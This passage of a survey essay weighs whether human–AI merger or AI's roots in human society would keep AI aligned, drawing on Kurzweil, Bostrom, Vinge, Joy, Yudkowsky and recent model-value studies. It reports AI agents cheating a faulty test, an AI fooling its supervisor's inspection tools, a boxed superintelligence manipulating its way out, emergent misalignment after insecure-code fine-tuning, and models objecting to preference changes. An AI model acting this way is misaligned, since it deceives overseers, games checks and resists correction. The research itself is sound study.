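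Altman thinks that something like this merge has already begun without implants. As evidence, he wrote that phones tell people what to do, that social media feeds determine how they feel, and that he has a very hard time resisting the algorithms himself. These examples are also evidence that people can merge with machines that serve someone else's aims, since owners design feeds to get more of whatever they want.

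### A way into the brain

Kurzweil raised the security problem himself, asking "who is controlling the nanobots?" and whom they were communicating with. He warned that attackers could use a software virus to infect the nanobots already in someone's head, then watch, influence or even control that person's thoughts.

Niplav adds that the attacker could be the AI at the other end of the connection. People have long practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but none at resisting signals sent straight to their neurons. An implant that could only read brain activity would be much safer, but it couldn't expand the mind as Kurzweil hoped. It also wouldn't stop every kind of manipulation. Niplav imagines an AI that understands the tools its supervisor uses to inspect it, and arranges its workings so that the tools appear to show it suffering from its confinement.

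Kurzweil had several replies:

- People could order the nanobots to leave, so the procedure would be reversible.
- Defenses would develop as they did against computer viruses, which do far less harm than computers do good. People would also take deadly threats more seriously than they take computer viruses.
- Engineers could give up a few especially dangerous designs, such as machines that copy themselves in the natural environment. Other self-copying machines would have to fetch their instructions from a secure central server, a scheme called the Broadcast Architecture.

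The comparison with computer viruses is partly fair, but an attack that gently shifts people's opinions kills nobody, so by Kurzweil's own reasoning it would provoke a weak response. The order to leave is useless if the attack has removed the victim's wish to give it. The Broadcast Architecture protects against runaway copying rather than mind control, and its server would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to control all the machines at once.

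### AI with no human part

Even if merger worked perfectly for everyone who tried it, companies could still build AI systems that were not merged with anyone. Kurzweil expected entirely nonbiological minds to exist alongside enhanced brains in the later twenty-first century, and he counted those minds as human because of their origins. That amounts to claiming that their values would come from humans, which would have to be true to avoid conflict whether or not anyone merged.

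Once AI is stronger than people, AI systems that have not merged with humans would also have an advantage. The human partner would add little, as in chess, and niplav points out that teams that drop the person can win.

Advanced AI will probably arrive before people can merge with it. On Kurzweil's timetable, human-level AI comes before the nanobots. Uploading looks slower still. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post, reports that experts expect the first human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest. Even with help from a superintelligent AI, the post estimates 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change over time, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice and another 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. These steps mostly have to happen in sequence, so a superintelligence would exist for 7 to 20 months before the first upload.

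Merged people could perhaps ban or police separate AI. They would have to be strong enough to enforce the ban against faster systems, or persuade every developer to wait for them. If developers are willing to wait, their agreement is already preventing the conflict before anyone has merged.

### Competition after the merger

Even if everyone merged, every AI had a human part and nobody hacked anybody, the human part could still disappear. In one scenario from Bostrom's 2004 paper, uploaded people hire specialists to do more and more of their thinking. They rent arithmetic from one company and language from another, and finally use "executive-modules" that scan their goals and manage their affairs. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves are less efficient and get outcompeted. This could end in an immensely rich and intelligent society with nobody conscious in it. In another scenario, the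 workers stay conscious, but those who make time for jokes, music and friendship lose out to those who never stop working.

A small advantage in copying is enough for a rare kind of upload to catch up with a common one. Suppose there are 1,000 uploads with hobbies for every upload without any, and those without hobbies leave 10 per cent more copies in each round of copying. They catch up after 73 rounds, since 1.1⁷³ is roughly 1,050. Bostrom thought that a population of uploads might double in days. At five days a round, 73 rounds take one year.

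He raised these possibilities to undermine the assumption that evolution, left alone, leads to good outcomes, without predicting that they would happen. He also considered some hopeful replies. One was that humor and play might survive as displays of fitness, like the peacock's tail. But uploads wouldn't need to attract mates, and they could prove their abilities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect them.

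A more promising reply is that people who had kept their human qualities could join whichever coalition ended up winning a struggle for resources. If advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to an alliance and prove it, the winners would have to honor the bargain. Such an alliance may also be the best protection available to unenhanced humans, though they would need to make the bargain while they still had something to offer, and they would have to trust someone else's assurance that it was binding.

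Bostrom proposed taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds of the kind worth preserving. A single country that did this would fall behind its rivals, so he argued that it would take a "singleton", a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the top. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a moral code with some means of enforcement. A bad singleton would have no rival to replace it. Merger wouldn't by itself produce a singleton, though it would produce the minds that needed one.

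### Could interfaces or uploads help with alignment?

A more modest hope is that brain interfaces or uploads would help researchers align AI systems that stay separate from humans. The literature on this is small and is mostly forum posts and workshop reports.

Developers already train AI systems partly on people's ratings, which carry little information, and a brain interface could give much more detailed feedback. It might also let a supervisor follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and object to a suspicious step. Niplav's main doubt is that an interface improves supervision only by a constant factor. If the supervisor becomes twice as fast and the AI then does too, the gain is gone. People working to make AI more powerful would buy the same interfaces. After collecting the arguments, niplav raised the estimated value of this research by about half, but still preferred other work, such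 as learning to interpret neural networks. Feedback from the brain also shares a weakness with the woman's implant, because an AI that learns to produce a brain signal may find ways to do so without doing the person any good.

*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes how 16 researchers and specialists ranked six approaches to AI alignment, including interfaces that supply a reward signal, enhanced human researchers and uploads. They judged that the approaches with the most to offer were also the slowest and least feasible. They rated "cyborgism", which interleaves human and AI thinking and so comes closest to merger, lower because they thought it would be slow and difficult without helping alignment much. The organizers filled in the cost rankings themselves because nobody chose to join that group. These were opinions formed in two hours, but participants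 at a larger meeting in Berkeley the next year were no keener on implants. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, calls implants an expensive, slow and high-risk path to alignment. At that meeting, Jan Kirchner of OpenAI warned that even people with a direct connection to AI might be in danger.

The case for uploads is better in principle. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives two of Bostrom's reasons: people have long experience of predicting other people, and a copy of a human should start with human values. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions Eth's proposal to upload particularly moral people. Participants at the Berkeley meeting described uploads as potentially "aligned by default". *Digital people could make AI safer* is also hopeful, but it concedes that uploads look a long way off, whereas AI might be close.

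An upload might not stay trustworthy, however. According to the literature review, with different abilities and very different surroundings, an upload might not remain as moral as the original. At Berkeley, Maria Avramidou of Oxford accepted that a successful upload would start with human values, but argued that selection among copies could change those values over time. The copy might also be slightly inaccurate. The 2026 post on emulation compares learning errors in the simulated brain to the effects of taking a drug for years, which would leave the person recognizable but with altered emotions and personality. It estimates that running one upload would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour for at most five times human speed, or at least $4,000 per hour of human thought.

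The research could also do harm before anyone succeeded. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true upload would be mostly aligned and could be a great help, but argues that researchers would learn to imitate parts of the brain long before the whole, and that AI developers would use those parts. Filling the gaps with machine learning would make this worse, because the result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then drift away from human behavior as its inhuman learning methods took effect.

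In comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended mapping the brain's connections. He thinks that the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which would help anyone build powerful AI, and that much of it can already be studied. Innate drives such as compassion depend on a few thousand distinctive groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain. At the current pace of about ten groups a year, biologists would need centuries to characterize them all. A complete map would show them which groups to study first, and might help AI developers learn how to build something kind. The post's author replied that research safe enough to publish would probably miss the hardest parts of alignment. Byrnes agreed with the post's main point that a project aiming at complete uploads would probably produce dangerous AI methods first.

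## Would AI built into human society inherit human values?

If merging with machines doesn't bring peace, the aims of separate AI systems matter a great deal. Kurzweil expected these systems to share human aims because people were building them into human society. His best-known short statement of this view is "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence", an essay that TIME published in December 2014. He was responding to the physicist Stephen Hawking and to Musk. Hawking had said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", as quoted by the South African site Thought Leader. Musk had told a symposium at MIT that AI could be humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Business Insider's *KURZWEIL*.

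### Institutions as the main safeguard

Kurzweil wrote that AI is "in 1 billion or 2 billion hands", unlike in films, where one or two groups fight for control of "the AI". A child in Africa with a smartphone, he wrote, has better access to knowledge than the US president had 20 years earlier. Groups of people, each helped by AI, would still come into conflict, but violence has fallen enormously. Kurzweil cited the psychologist Steven Pinker, who estimated that the rate of death in war had fallen by a factor of hundreds over six centuries. Biologists, Kurzweil added, had shown that experts can keep a dangerous technology safe. Since AI was already part of human civilization, he concluded, the most important way to keep it safe was to work on "our human governance and social institutions".

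Kurzweil had reached the same conclusion in *The Singularity Is Near*, partly because he thought technical controls would fail. The Broadcast Architecture, his scheme for controlling nanobots, depends on the nanobots being stupid, and an intelligent machine would get around it. Against hostile AI, he wrote, "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable", because a greater intelligence will always find a way past the safeguards of a lesser one. He thought people could make AI more likely to reflect "liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity", chiefly by practising those values themselves. He admitted that this was vague and "certainly not foolproof".

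Against this argument, Hibbard pointed out that a greater intelligence will get past a safeguard only if it wants to, so engineers could try to design an AI that doesn't want to. Kurzweil also relied on AI having good motives, but he expected it to pick them up from society, whereas Hibbard wanted engineers to design them and governments to regulate the engineers.

Kurzweil's example from biology is the Asilomar conference of 1975. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments for ten months, then agreed on containment rules and banned certain experiments. Kurzweil wrote in 2014 that there had been no significant problems in 39 years. That overstates the safety record, since a teenager died in 1999 in a gene therapy trial that used an engineered virus, but the epidemics people had feared from gene splicing did not occur. The example is still a poor guide to AI, because bacteria don't try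 to escape from a sealed laboratory. By Kurzweil's own argument about nanobots, containment works when the thing contained isn't intelligent.

The fall in violence is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns how people treat other people, whom they can usually trade with and often have reason to fear. A machine that didn't need people and had nothing to fear from them would lack these reasons for restraint.

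That leaves the claim that AI will take on human values. Kurzweil wrote that it "will reflect our values because it will be us", which runs together three mechanisms:

- **Descent.** People make the machines, so the machines carry on human purposes.
- **Selection.** Customers and laws reward AI that serves people and get rid of AI that doesn't.
- **Learning.** AI absorbs human culture, including its values.

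### Does making a machine give it your aims?

A creature's aims don't have to match its ancestors' interests or the pressures that shaped it. Kurzweil introduced his safety program with a joke by the astronomer Seth Shostak, who said that people essentially come from goldfish but didn't turn around and kill all the goldfish. However, people do catch other fish by the billion. Natural selection also favored the people who left the most offspring, yet many people use contraception.

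Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the general point as the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A machine could be brilliant at science and strategy and have no goal except making paperclips. Because the thesis is only about what is possible, it doesn't show how likely such a machine is or that AI will have bad goals. But it removes one reason for expecting good ones, the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it.

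Yudkowsky, who had once welcomed superintelligence but had come to fear it, argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* (now online at Read the Sequences) that a rough likeness to human values would not be enough, though an optimist might think it would. He wrote that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. Metamorals are the standards people use to criticize and revise their morals. In his example, an AI that had every human value but never got bored might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

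Some simple arithmetic shows when he is right. Suppose ten things matter and an AI has 100 units of resources to divide among them, but it knows about only nine. If the value of each thing is the square root of what it receives, and the total is the sum, the best possible result is

10 × √10 ≈ 31.6

The AI gives the tenth thing nothing and splits everything among the other nine:

9 × √(100/9) = 30

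In the example, leaving out the tenth good loses only 5 per cent of the value if the ten amounts are added. If they are multiplied, a zero for that good makes the total zero. Human values are fragile, then, where one good multiplies the others. Consciousness seems to work this way, since art and friendship would be worth little if nobody experienced them. Many other goods probably just add to the total. The example also assumes that a single AI with a fixed goal controls all the resources, which makes any omission as harmful as it can be.

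Yudkowsky expected some readers to say that his values were parochial and that a galaxy of strange minds with their own interests would be fine. He answered that he would welcome such a galaxy but doubted that machines with arbitrary goals would produce one, because curiosity and the enjoyment of variety are human values that somebody has to pass on. This is also an objection to Moravec, who was content to leave the future to humanity's heirs but gave weak reasons for expecting them to stay interesting.

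AI's origin in human society therefore gives people only an opportunity to pass on their values. Whether they do depends on what happens while the AI is being built and afterward.

### Would markets and laws keep AI on humanity's side?

Kurzweil trusted an open market more than secret government programs. He argued that if AI arrives in small steps and each step has to win customers, the technology will come to embody widespread human values. This is partly true. A company whose AI deletes its customers' files will lose customers, and a court may make it pay damages. But buyers can reward only what they notice, and they have little reason to care about harm to other people.

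*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a more serious problem, arguing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they can't run without people. For example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee to anyone who can pay, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labor for over a century. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given even some autocrats a reason to build schools. Ideologies need living followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out.

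Once AI can do the work more cheaply, these reasons for looking after people weaken. This can happen without any AI plotting it, because a firm that keeps people in charge loses business to a faster rival, and a government faces similar pressure from other governments. The changes also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying against laws that protect workers, and a state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to resist.

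People could lose much of their leverage over the state if AI reduces labor's share of income. In a state that taxes all income at the same rate, if labor earns 60 per cent of income, workers who stop work and pay no tax deprive the state of 60 per cent of its revenue. If AI has reduced labor's share to 5 per cent, the same protest deprives the state of only 5 per cent, so the state could more easily wait for the protest to end.

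Pensioners are a good counterexample. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have kept generous benefits because they vote. Perhaps people without jobs could do the same, especially if machines had to obey the kind of corporate law that Moravec wanted to build into them. But younger voters support pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old, neither of which is true of an AI system. The evidence from oil-rich countries is also mixed. Rulers who can live on oil money have often allowed their citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That suggests people should secure their protections before their work loses its value.

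Kulveit and colleagues may also underestimate resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including theirs, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people slowly lose influence. People who are losing their incomes can vote, strike and sue long before they have lost all their power, and they might well interrupt that progress. But *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people may not see what is happening, because they could be getting richer even as their share of the economy shrinks.

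The outcome is very uncertain. Kurzweil assumed that stable institutions would shape AI, but Kulveit and colleagues show that AI could change the institutions first. Kurzweil himself only hoped that human values would "remain influential" once biological intelligence had given way to machines.

### A billion users and a few owners

The billion people Kurzweil describes as having AI in their hands use it but don't control it. The company that runs an AI decides how to train it, can change it for everybody overnight and can switch it off. Three companies own the strongest public models. The films Kurzweil made fun of, in which a few groups compete to control the AI, resemble this arrangement more than his essay allowed.

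Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can download and modify the models. This spreads control, but it also lets anyone train the good behavior out of a model.

Even if AI systems had only a few owners, their billion users might be safer if the systems differed as much as people do, because no single mistake would then affect everyone. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested how much models differ by turning 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had four answers expressing different values, such as security, tradition or benevolence. Ten leading models, five American and five Chinese, chose almost identically. The correlation between any two models' value profiles was between 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match. For pairs of people, it ranged from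 −0.79, which is close to opposite, to 0.98. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared 150,000 model queries with the World Values Survey and also found that advanced models don't reflect the diversity of human values.

### What language models learn from human writing

Of Kurzweil's three mechanisms, learning has gained the most support since he wrote. Developers of language models train a network to predict text that people wrote, and to predict well what someone will write about a betrayal, the network has to learn how people judge betrayals. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. They don't have to write down everything people care about, a task that Yudkowsky could reasonably worry in 2009 that programmers would never manage.

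Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the best recent defense of optimism on this question. He argues that living things have goals of their own because they have to keep themselves alive. Animals that failed to look for water or spit out bitter berries left fewer descendants. A language model has no such history and takes its goals from people's prompts, so it has no drive to survive or dominate. But it absorbs human values along with human knowledge, and it couldn't think well without those values. An intelligence with no sense of what matters would have to examine every consequence of every action and would never finish, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

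He is probably right that a useful AI needs a human sense of relevance, but that sense can serve any aim. A good swindler understands what matters to his victims. A model also doesn't need an inherited survival drive to try to stay switched on. If a user tells it to earn as much money as possible, staying on helps it do so. People can't work out all the consequences of their actions either, but the frame problem hasn't stopped them from pursuing crude goals single-mindedly.

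The most favorable evidence comes from ordinary use. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, took 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some judgement. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had given most of the answers, to label the values Claude expressed, and found 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness and professionalism, each in 23 per cent of these conversations, and transparency, in 17 per cent. Claude usually supported users' values, particularly ones such as community building. It strongly resisted users' values in 3 per cent of conversations, typically when users wanted to break rules. Anthropic used its own product to evaluate its own product, though human reviewers agreed with nearly 99 per cent of the labels they checked. A larger limitation is that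 most users wanted ordinary help, so few of the conversations tested whether Claude would behave badly when given a reason to.

A harder test is whether models make the same moral judgements as people, and for the same reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of human annotators and seven models on 500 short moral cases. The three leading models agreed with the human majority in 88 to 89 per cent of cases. For three of the five kinds of case, people and models also picked their reasons from a list. Where they could pick several, the researchers measured overlap as the number of reasons both picked divided by the number at least one of them picked. If a person picks harm and dishonesty and a model picks harm and disrespect, the overlap is one third.

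| What the annotators explained | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why an act is wrong (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Which principles bear on a duty (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What makes an excuse good or bad (share that match) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why a treatment is fair or unfair (share that match) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The warning in the paper's title is fair, but the differences between people and the models are modest. People disagree with each other about reasons almost as much as they disagree with the models. The human answers also came from only five annotators, who can't represent humanity. The models agree with one another much more than people do, as they did on the Reddit questions.

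*Utility Engineering* gives a less reassuring picture. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome *x* an average score *μₓ* and a spread *σₓ*, fitted so that the chance of a model preferring *x* to *y* was

Φ[(*μₓ* − *μᵧ*)/√(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)]

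where Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. The larger the model, the better such scores predicted its choices. The largest models contradicted themselves, by preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, less than 1 per cent of the time. Some of these consistent preferences were ugly. OpenAI's GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. On the other hand, larger models generally disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

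The ten-to-one figure needs some care. The researchers assumed that the score for saving *N* lives in a country is *a* ln *N* + *b*. One Japanese life then equals *N* American lives when

*N* = exp[(*b*ᴊᴀᴘᴀɴ − *b*ᴜꜱ)/*a*]

with *a* taken from the American curve. If the difference between the two *b* values is 0.23 and *a* is 0.5, the ratio is only 1.6 to one. If *a* is 0.1, which means that the model hardly reacts to the number of lives, the same difference gives ten to one. A dramatic ratio can therefore come from a slight national bias combined with numbness to large numbers, which people also have. Still, nobody at OpenAI set out to teach GPT-4o to value some nationalities above others, so training passed on or created preferences that its developers didn't choose.

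### From knowing values to acting on them

Most of these tests measure what a model says or picks from a list, but an AI could know human values perfectly and still not act on them.

In the Reddit study, Huang and colleagues averaged the models' choices and the people's choices and found that the two rankings of values matched almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99. But the models' answers to a standard questionnaire about their values correlated only weakly with their choices, at 0.32. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41. The choices were answers to multiple-choice questions, so we can infer little about conduct from these correlations. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, came closer to testing conduct by having models write dialogue for 4,941 everyday situations. The dialogue often failed to follow the values the models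 had just stated, even when they reasoned about those values first.

Good behavior can also be easy to undo. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, up from none, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

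In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, and the same code didn't have this effect. The models seem to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code. Human writing contains villains as well as decent people, and a plausible explanation is that the extra training moved the model away from the decent characters and towards the villains. The effect also appeared in a model that hadn't yet been trained in good behavior, so such training can't be the cause. An optimist can take some comfort from this, because a model that connects insecure code with tyranny has evidently learned a broad idea of badness, though that knowledge didn't prevent it from behaving badly.

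*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the closest test of Kurzweil's idea that AI will take on the norms of the society around it. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave programming problems to about 20,000 AI agents. One of the tests that checked their code was faulty and rejected correct code, so an agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code and fail. Some agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions and whether each had passed.

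| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work on the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat on the record | 94% |
| A cheat on the record, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| In a network of 256, with no cheating neighbor | 2% |
| In a network of 256, with a cheating neighbor | 44% |

Kurzweil was right that AI can take on the norms of its surroundings, but these agents took on the norms that applied in practice rather than the written ones. The rule prohibited cheating, but the check rewarded it, and most agents cheated. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading one sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. People behave similarly when they see others break a rule and get away with it.

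Some of the results support Kurzweil's faith in institutions. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning from an honest agent the number fell to 12, and after two it fell to 2. But warnings worked much less well once the check had accepted a cheat, and 82 per cent of agents then cheated despite a warning. So good institutions help, provided they reward the right thing. The results from the networks were also somewhat reassuring, since all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule.

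Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. The others saw the same bad example, so the difference probably came from how Anthropic had trained it. That favors Hibbard's approach of engineering an AI's motives over Kurzweil's hope that it would get them from society. But Vaid warns against reading too much into the ranking of models, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

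### Which human values?

Human values include bad ones, and racism and cruelty are as much a part of the written record as kindness. Kurzweil listed the values he liked, namely liberty, tolerance, knowledge and diversity, but many people in 2005 would have ranked obedience or faith above some of them. If a language model had been trained in 1800 on the books of the day, its training data would have included many defenses of slavery.

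Somebody has to choose which of a model's learned values to strengthen, and at present developers do this when they decide which answers to reward. Mazeika and colleagues tried a more democratic method. They used US census data to simulate a citizens' assembly and trained a model to share the assembly's preferences. The model became less politically biased, and the change carried over to questions outside its training. The experiment tested the technique, but because the citizens were simulated, it doesn't show what a real assembly would want.

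Any such choice also has to stay open to revision, because people's values change. The campaign against slavery succeeded partly because each generation could reject some of what its parents believed. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their own preferences had reversed, the larger models objected more. The models only answered questions and did nothing to resist. But if more capable systems acted to preserve their preferences, learning the values of the 2020s well might make them harder to correct later.

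## How did early singularitarians come to fear superintelligence?

The first people to worry about these dangers were mostly enthusiasts. Vernor Vinge, who popularized the idea of the singularity, described both the hope and the danger at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

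### Vinge's search for a safer road

Vinge didn't think anyone could prevent this. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic or military advantages that a government that banned one would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also rejected a proposal by Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology, to confine a superintelligence and inspect its results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being a prisoner in a house whose owners think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take 32 seconds of the owners' time, so the prisoner could spend years composing "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. The example assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the owners will act on advice they can't check. Vinge had no more faith in built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a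 machine less capable, and competitors would build machines without them.

Vinge wrote that the outcome of superintelligence could be "pretty bad". Humanity might become extinct, but he thought there might be something scarier. Just as people put animals to use, superintelligences might keep minds of human ability as components, some so devoted to one task that a psychiatrist today would commit them to a hospital. He recalled I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", under which everyone should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Vinge loved the idea but found it hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it.

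He looked for a safer approach in what he called intelligence amplification, making people more intelligent with computers, networks and brain interfaces. He expected this to be much easier than building AI from nothing, because humans had already evolved solutions to the hardest problems. He suggested letting human–computer teams enter chess tournaments, and thought that a brain link of even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients. He did not call for cutting AI research.

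By the end of the paper, Vinge admitted that amplifying human intelligence wasn't clearly safer than building AI. One of his reviewers had pointed out that it could create a "rather sinister elite". People evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human. This is awkward for advocates of merger, who usually assume the human part is the safe part. Vinge's guess that amplification would be easier than AI has also held up poorly, since AI has advanced much further than brain interfaces.

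### Joy and Kurzweil

The fear reached the general public in April 2000, when *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Markoff (2000) reported that his view departed from the industry's usual optimism. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because, unlike a bomb, an engineered germ, nanobot or robot might copy itself. Genetic engineering and nanotechnology also require knowledge more than rare materials, so a small group could misuse them. He also feared that robots more intelligent than people might not stay friendly.

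Joy's remedy was "relinquishment". In his reply, Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the Extropian philosopher Max More quotes Joy as wanting to hold back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, wrote that he shared Joy's concerns and had helped bring them to Joy's attention, though many people expected him to deny the dangers. Under the law of accelerating returns, dangers arrive sooner, as do benefits. When a Nobel laureate told a panel that self-copying nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that a hundred years of progress at the current rate would take only 25 years.

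What he opposed was giving up whole fields of research, for four reasons:

- It would abandon people with cancer and other diseases that the research might cure.
- It would be "economic suicide" for any company or country that tried it.
- The dangerous parts are hard to separate from the rest. Nanotechnology, for instance, is what results when many unrelated projects all make things smaller. Kurzweil quoted a passage on how the parts of modern technology depend on each other, then revealed that he had taken it from Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber.
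- A ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people.

He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, meaning narrow bans such as the one Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed on nanobots that copy themselves in the wild. He also accepted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance. His specific bans all concerned nanotechnology, and he proposed none for machines more intelligent than people.

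The argument that a ban would drive work underground is stronger for work that needs little equipment. In support of it, More said that the world had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. But after eighty years only nine countries have them, though many others could have built them. One reason is that enriching uranium takes a large plant that is hard to hide. In 2000, an AI researcher needed little more than an ordinary computer, so a ban would have been nearly impossible to enforce. Developers now train the strongest models in enormous data centers, which makes the argument weaker for those models, though it will become stronger again as costs fall.

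Kurzweil took some comfort from the record of computer viruses. He estimated that the damage they do is much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers. Viruses kill nobody, and he expected people to respond far more strongly to lethal threats.

But harmless attacks are also what made the defenders good at their job. They have had decades of practice against viruses that everyone survived, while a lethal technology might allow them only one attempt. The 0.1 per cent is misleading too, because it is an average loss. Losing 0.1 per cent of the benefits every year hardly matters. A 0.1 per cent chance each year of losing everything adds up over a century to

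1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

The history of computer viruses is evidence only about the average loss.

More was much angrier with Joy than Kurzweil was. He called relinquishment "ethically appalling" because ageing was already making humanity extinct one person at a time, and research might stop it. But he conceded that transhumanists had to keep working on the danger of unfriendly AI, and he proposed merger as the answer. He argued that people should copy Microsoft's "embrace and extend" strategy towards new technology and absorb the machines before becoming their rivals.

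Five years later, Kurzweil joined Joy in asking for a limit on knowledge, though for one genome instead of the whole field Joy had wanted to limit. American scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed some 50 million people, and the government had put its full genome on the web. In *A recipe for destruction*, published in The New York Times, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called this "extremely foolish". They wrote that an atomic bomb in a city might kill a million people, whereas a virus like this could kill tens of millions and needs no plutonium. They wanted scientists to publish particular findings but share the genome itself only under suitable security.

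### Yudkowsky's case for haste

Eliezer Yudkowsky discovered the idea of the singularity in a library copy of Vinge's story *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 mailing-list post, he recalled thinking that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced his web page "Staring into the Singularity" at age 17. It included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

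Two weeks later, Yudkowsky explained to a skeptic on the list why haste was safe:

1. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch.
2. An intelligent mind checks these reasons. It won't cross the room if there is a tissue within reach.
3. Traced back far enough, human goals end in desires that came from evolution or upbringing and that nobody has justified.
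4. A mind far above the human level would question those desires as well, and would look for a goal that justifies itself.
5. Such a goal would be the same for every observer. If human lives have any objective meaning, a superintelligence would therefore know it and respect it.

He concluded that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off", where "Powers" was his word for superintelligences. He even advised against giving them anything like Asimov's laws, which might backfire badly. On this view, a safety measure could be dangerous because it might stop the machine from reasoning its way to the right goal.

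By 1998 he had added an argument from probability. Let *u* be the chance that something objectively matters. The expected value of an action is then

*u* × (its value if something matters) + (1 − *u*) × 0

The second term is always zero, so the best action is the same for any *u* above zero, and everyone can act as if something matters. Nobody knows what matters, so the sensible course is to build a superintelligence that can find out and act on it.

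This leaves out the possibility that things matter to people without mattering to every possible mind. If the chance of that is *r*, and an action is worth *H* to people, the sum gains a term *rH*, which isn't zero. Building a machine that doesn't care about people could make *H* hugely negative.

In the *Singularitarian Principles* of 2000, Yudkowsky also gave a reason for haste that didn't depend on objective morality. Sooner or later, he wrote, somebody would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He expected nanotechnology to lead to a very short war across the planet and wanted AI to come first. Yet he opposed any attempt to slow nanotechnology, comparing this to "trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". Like Kurzweil, he thought a ban would hand the technology to rogue states and terrorists.

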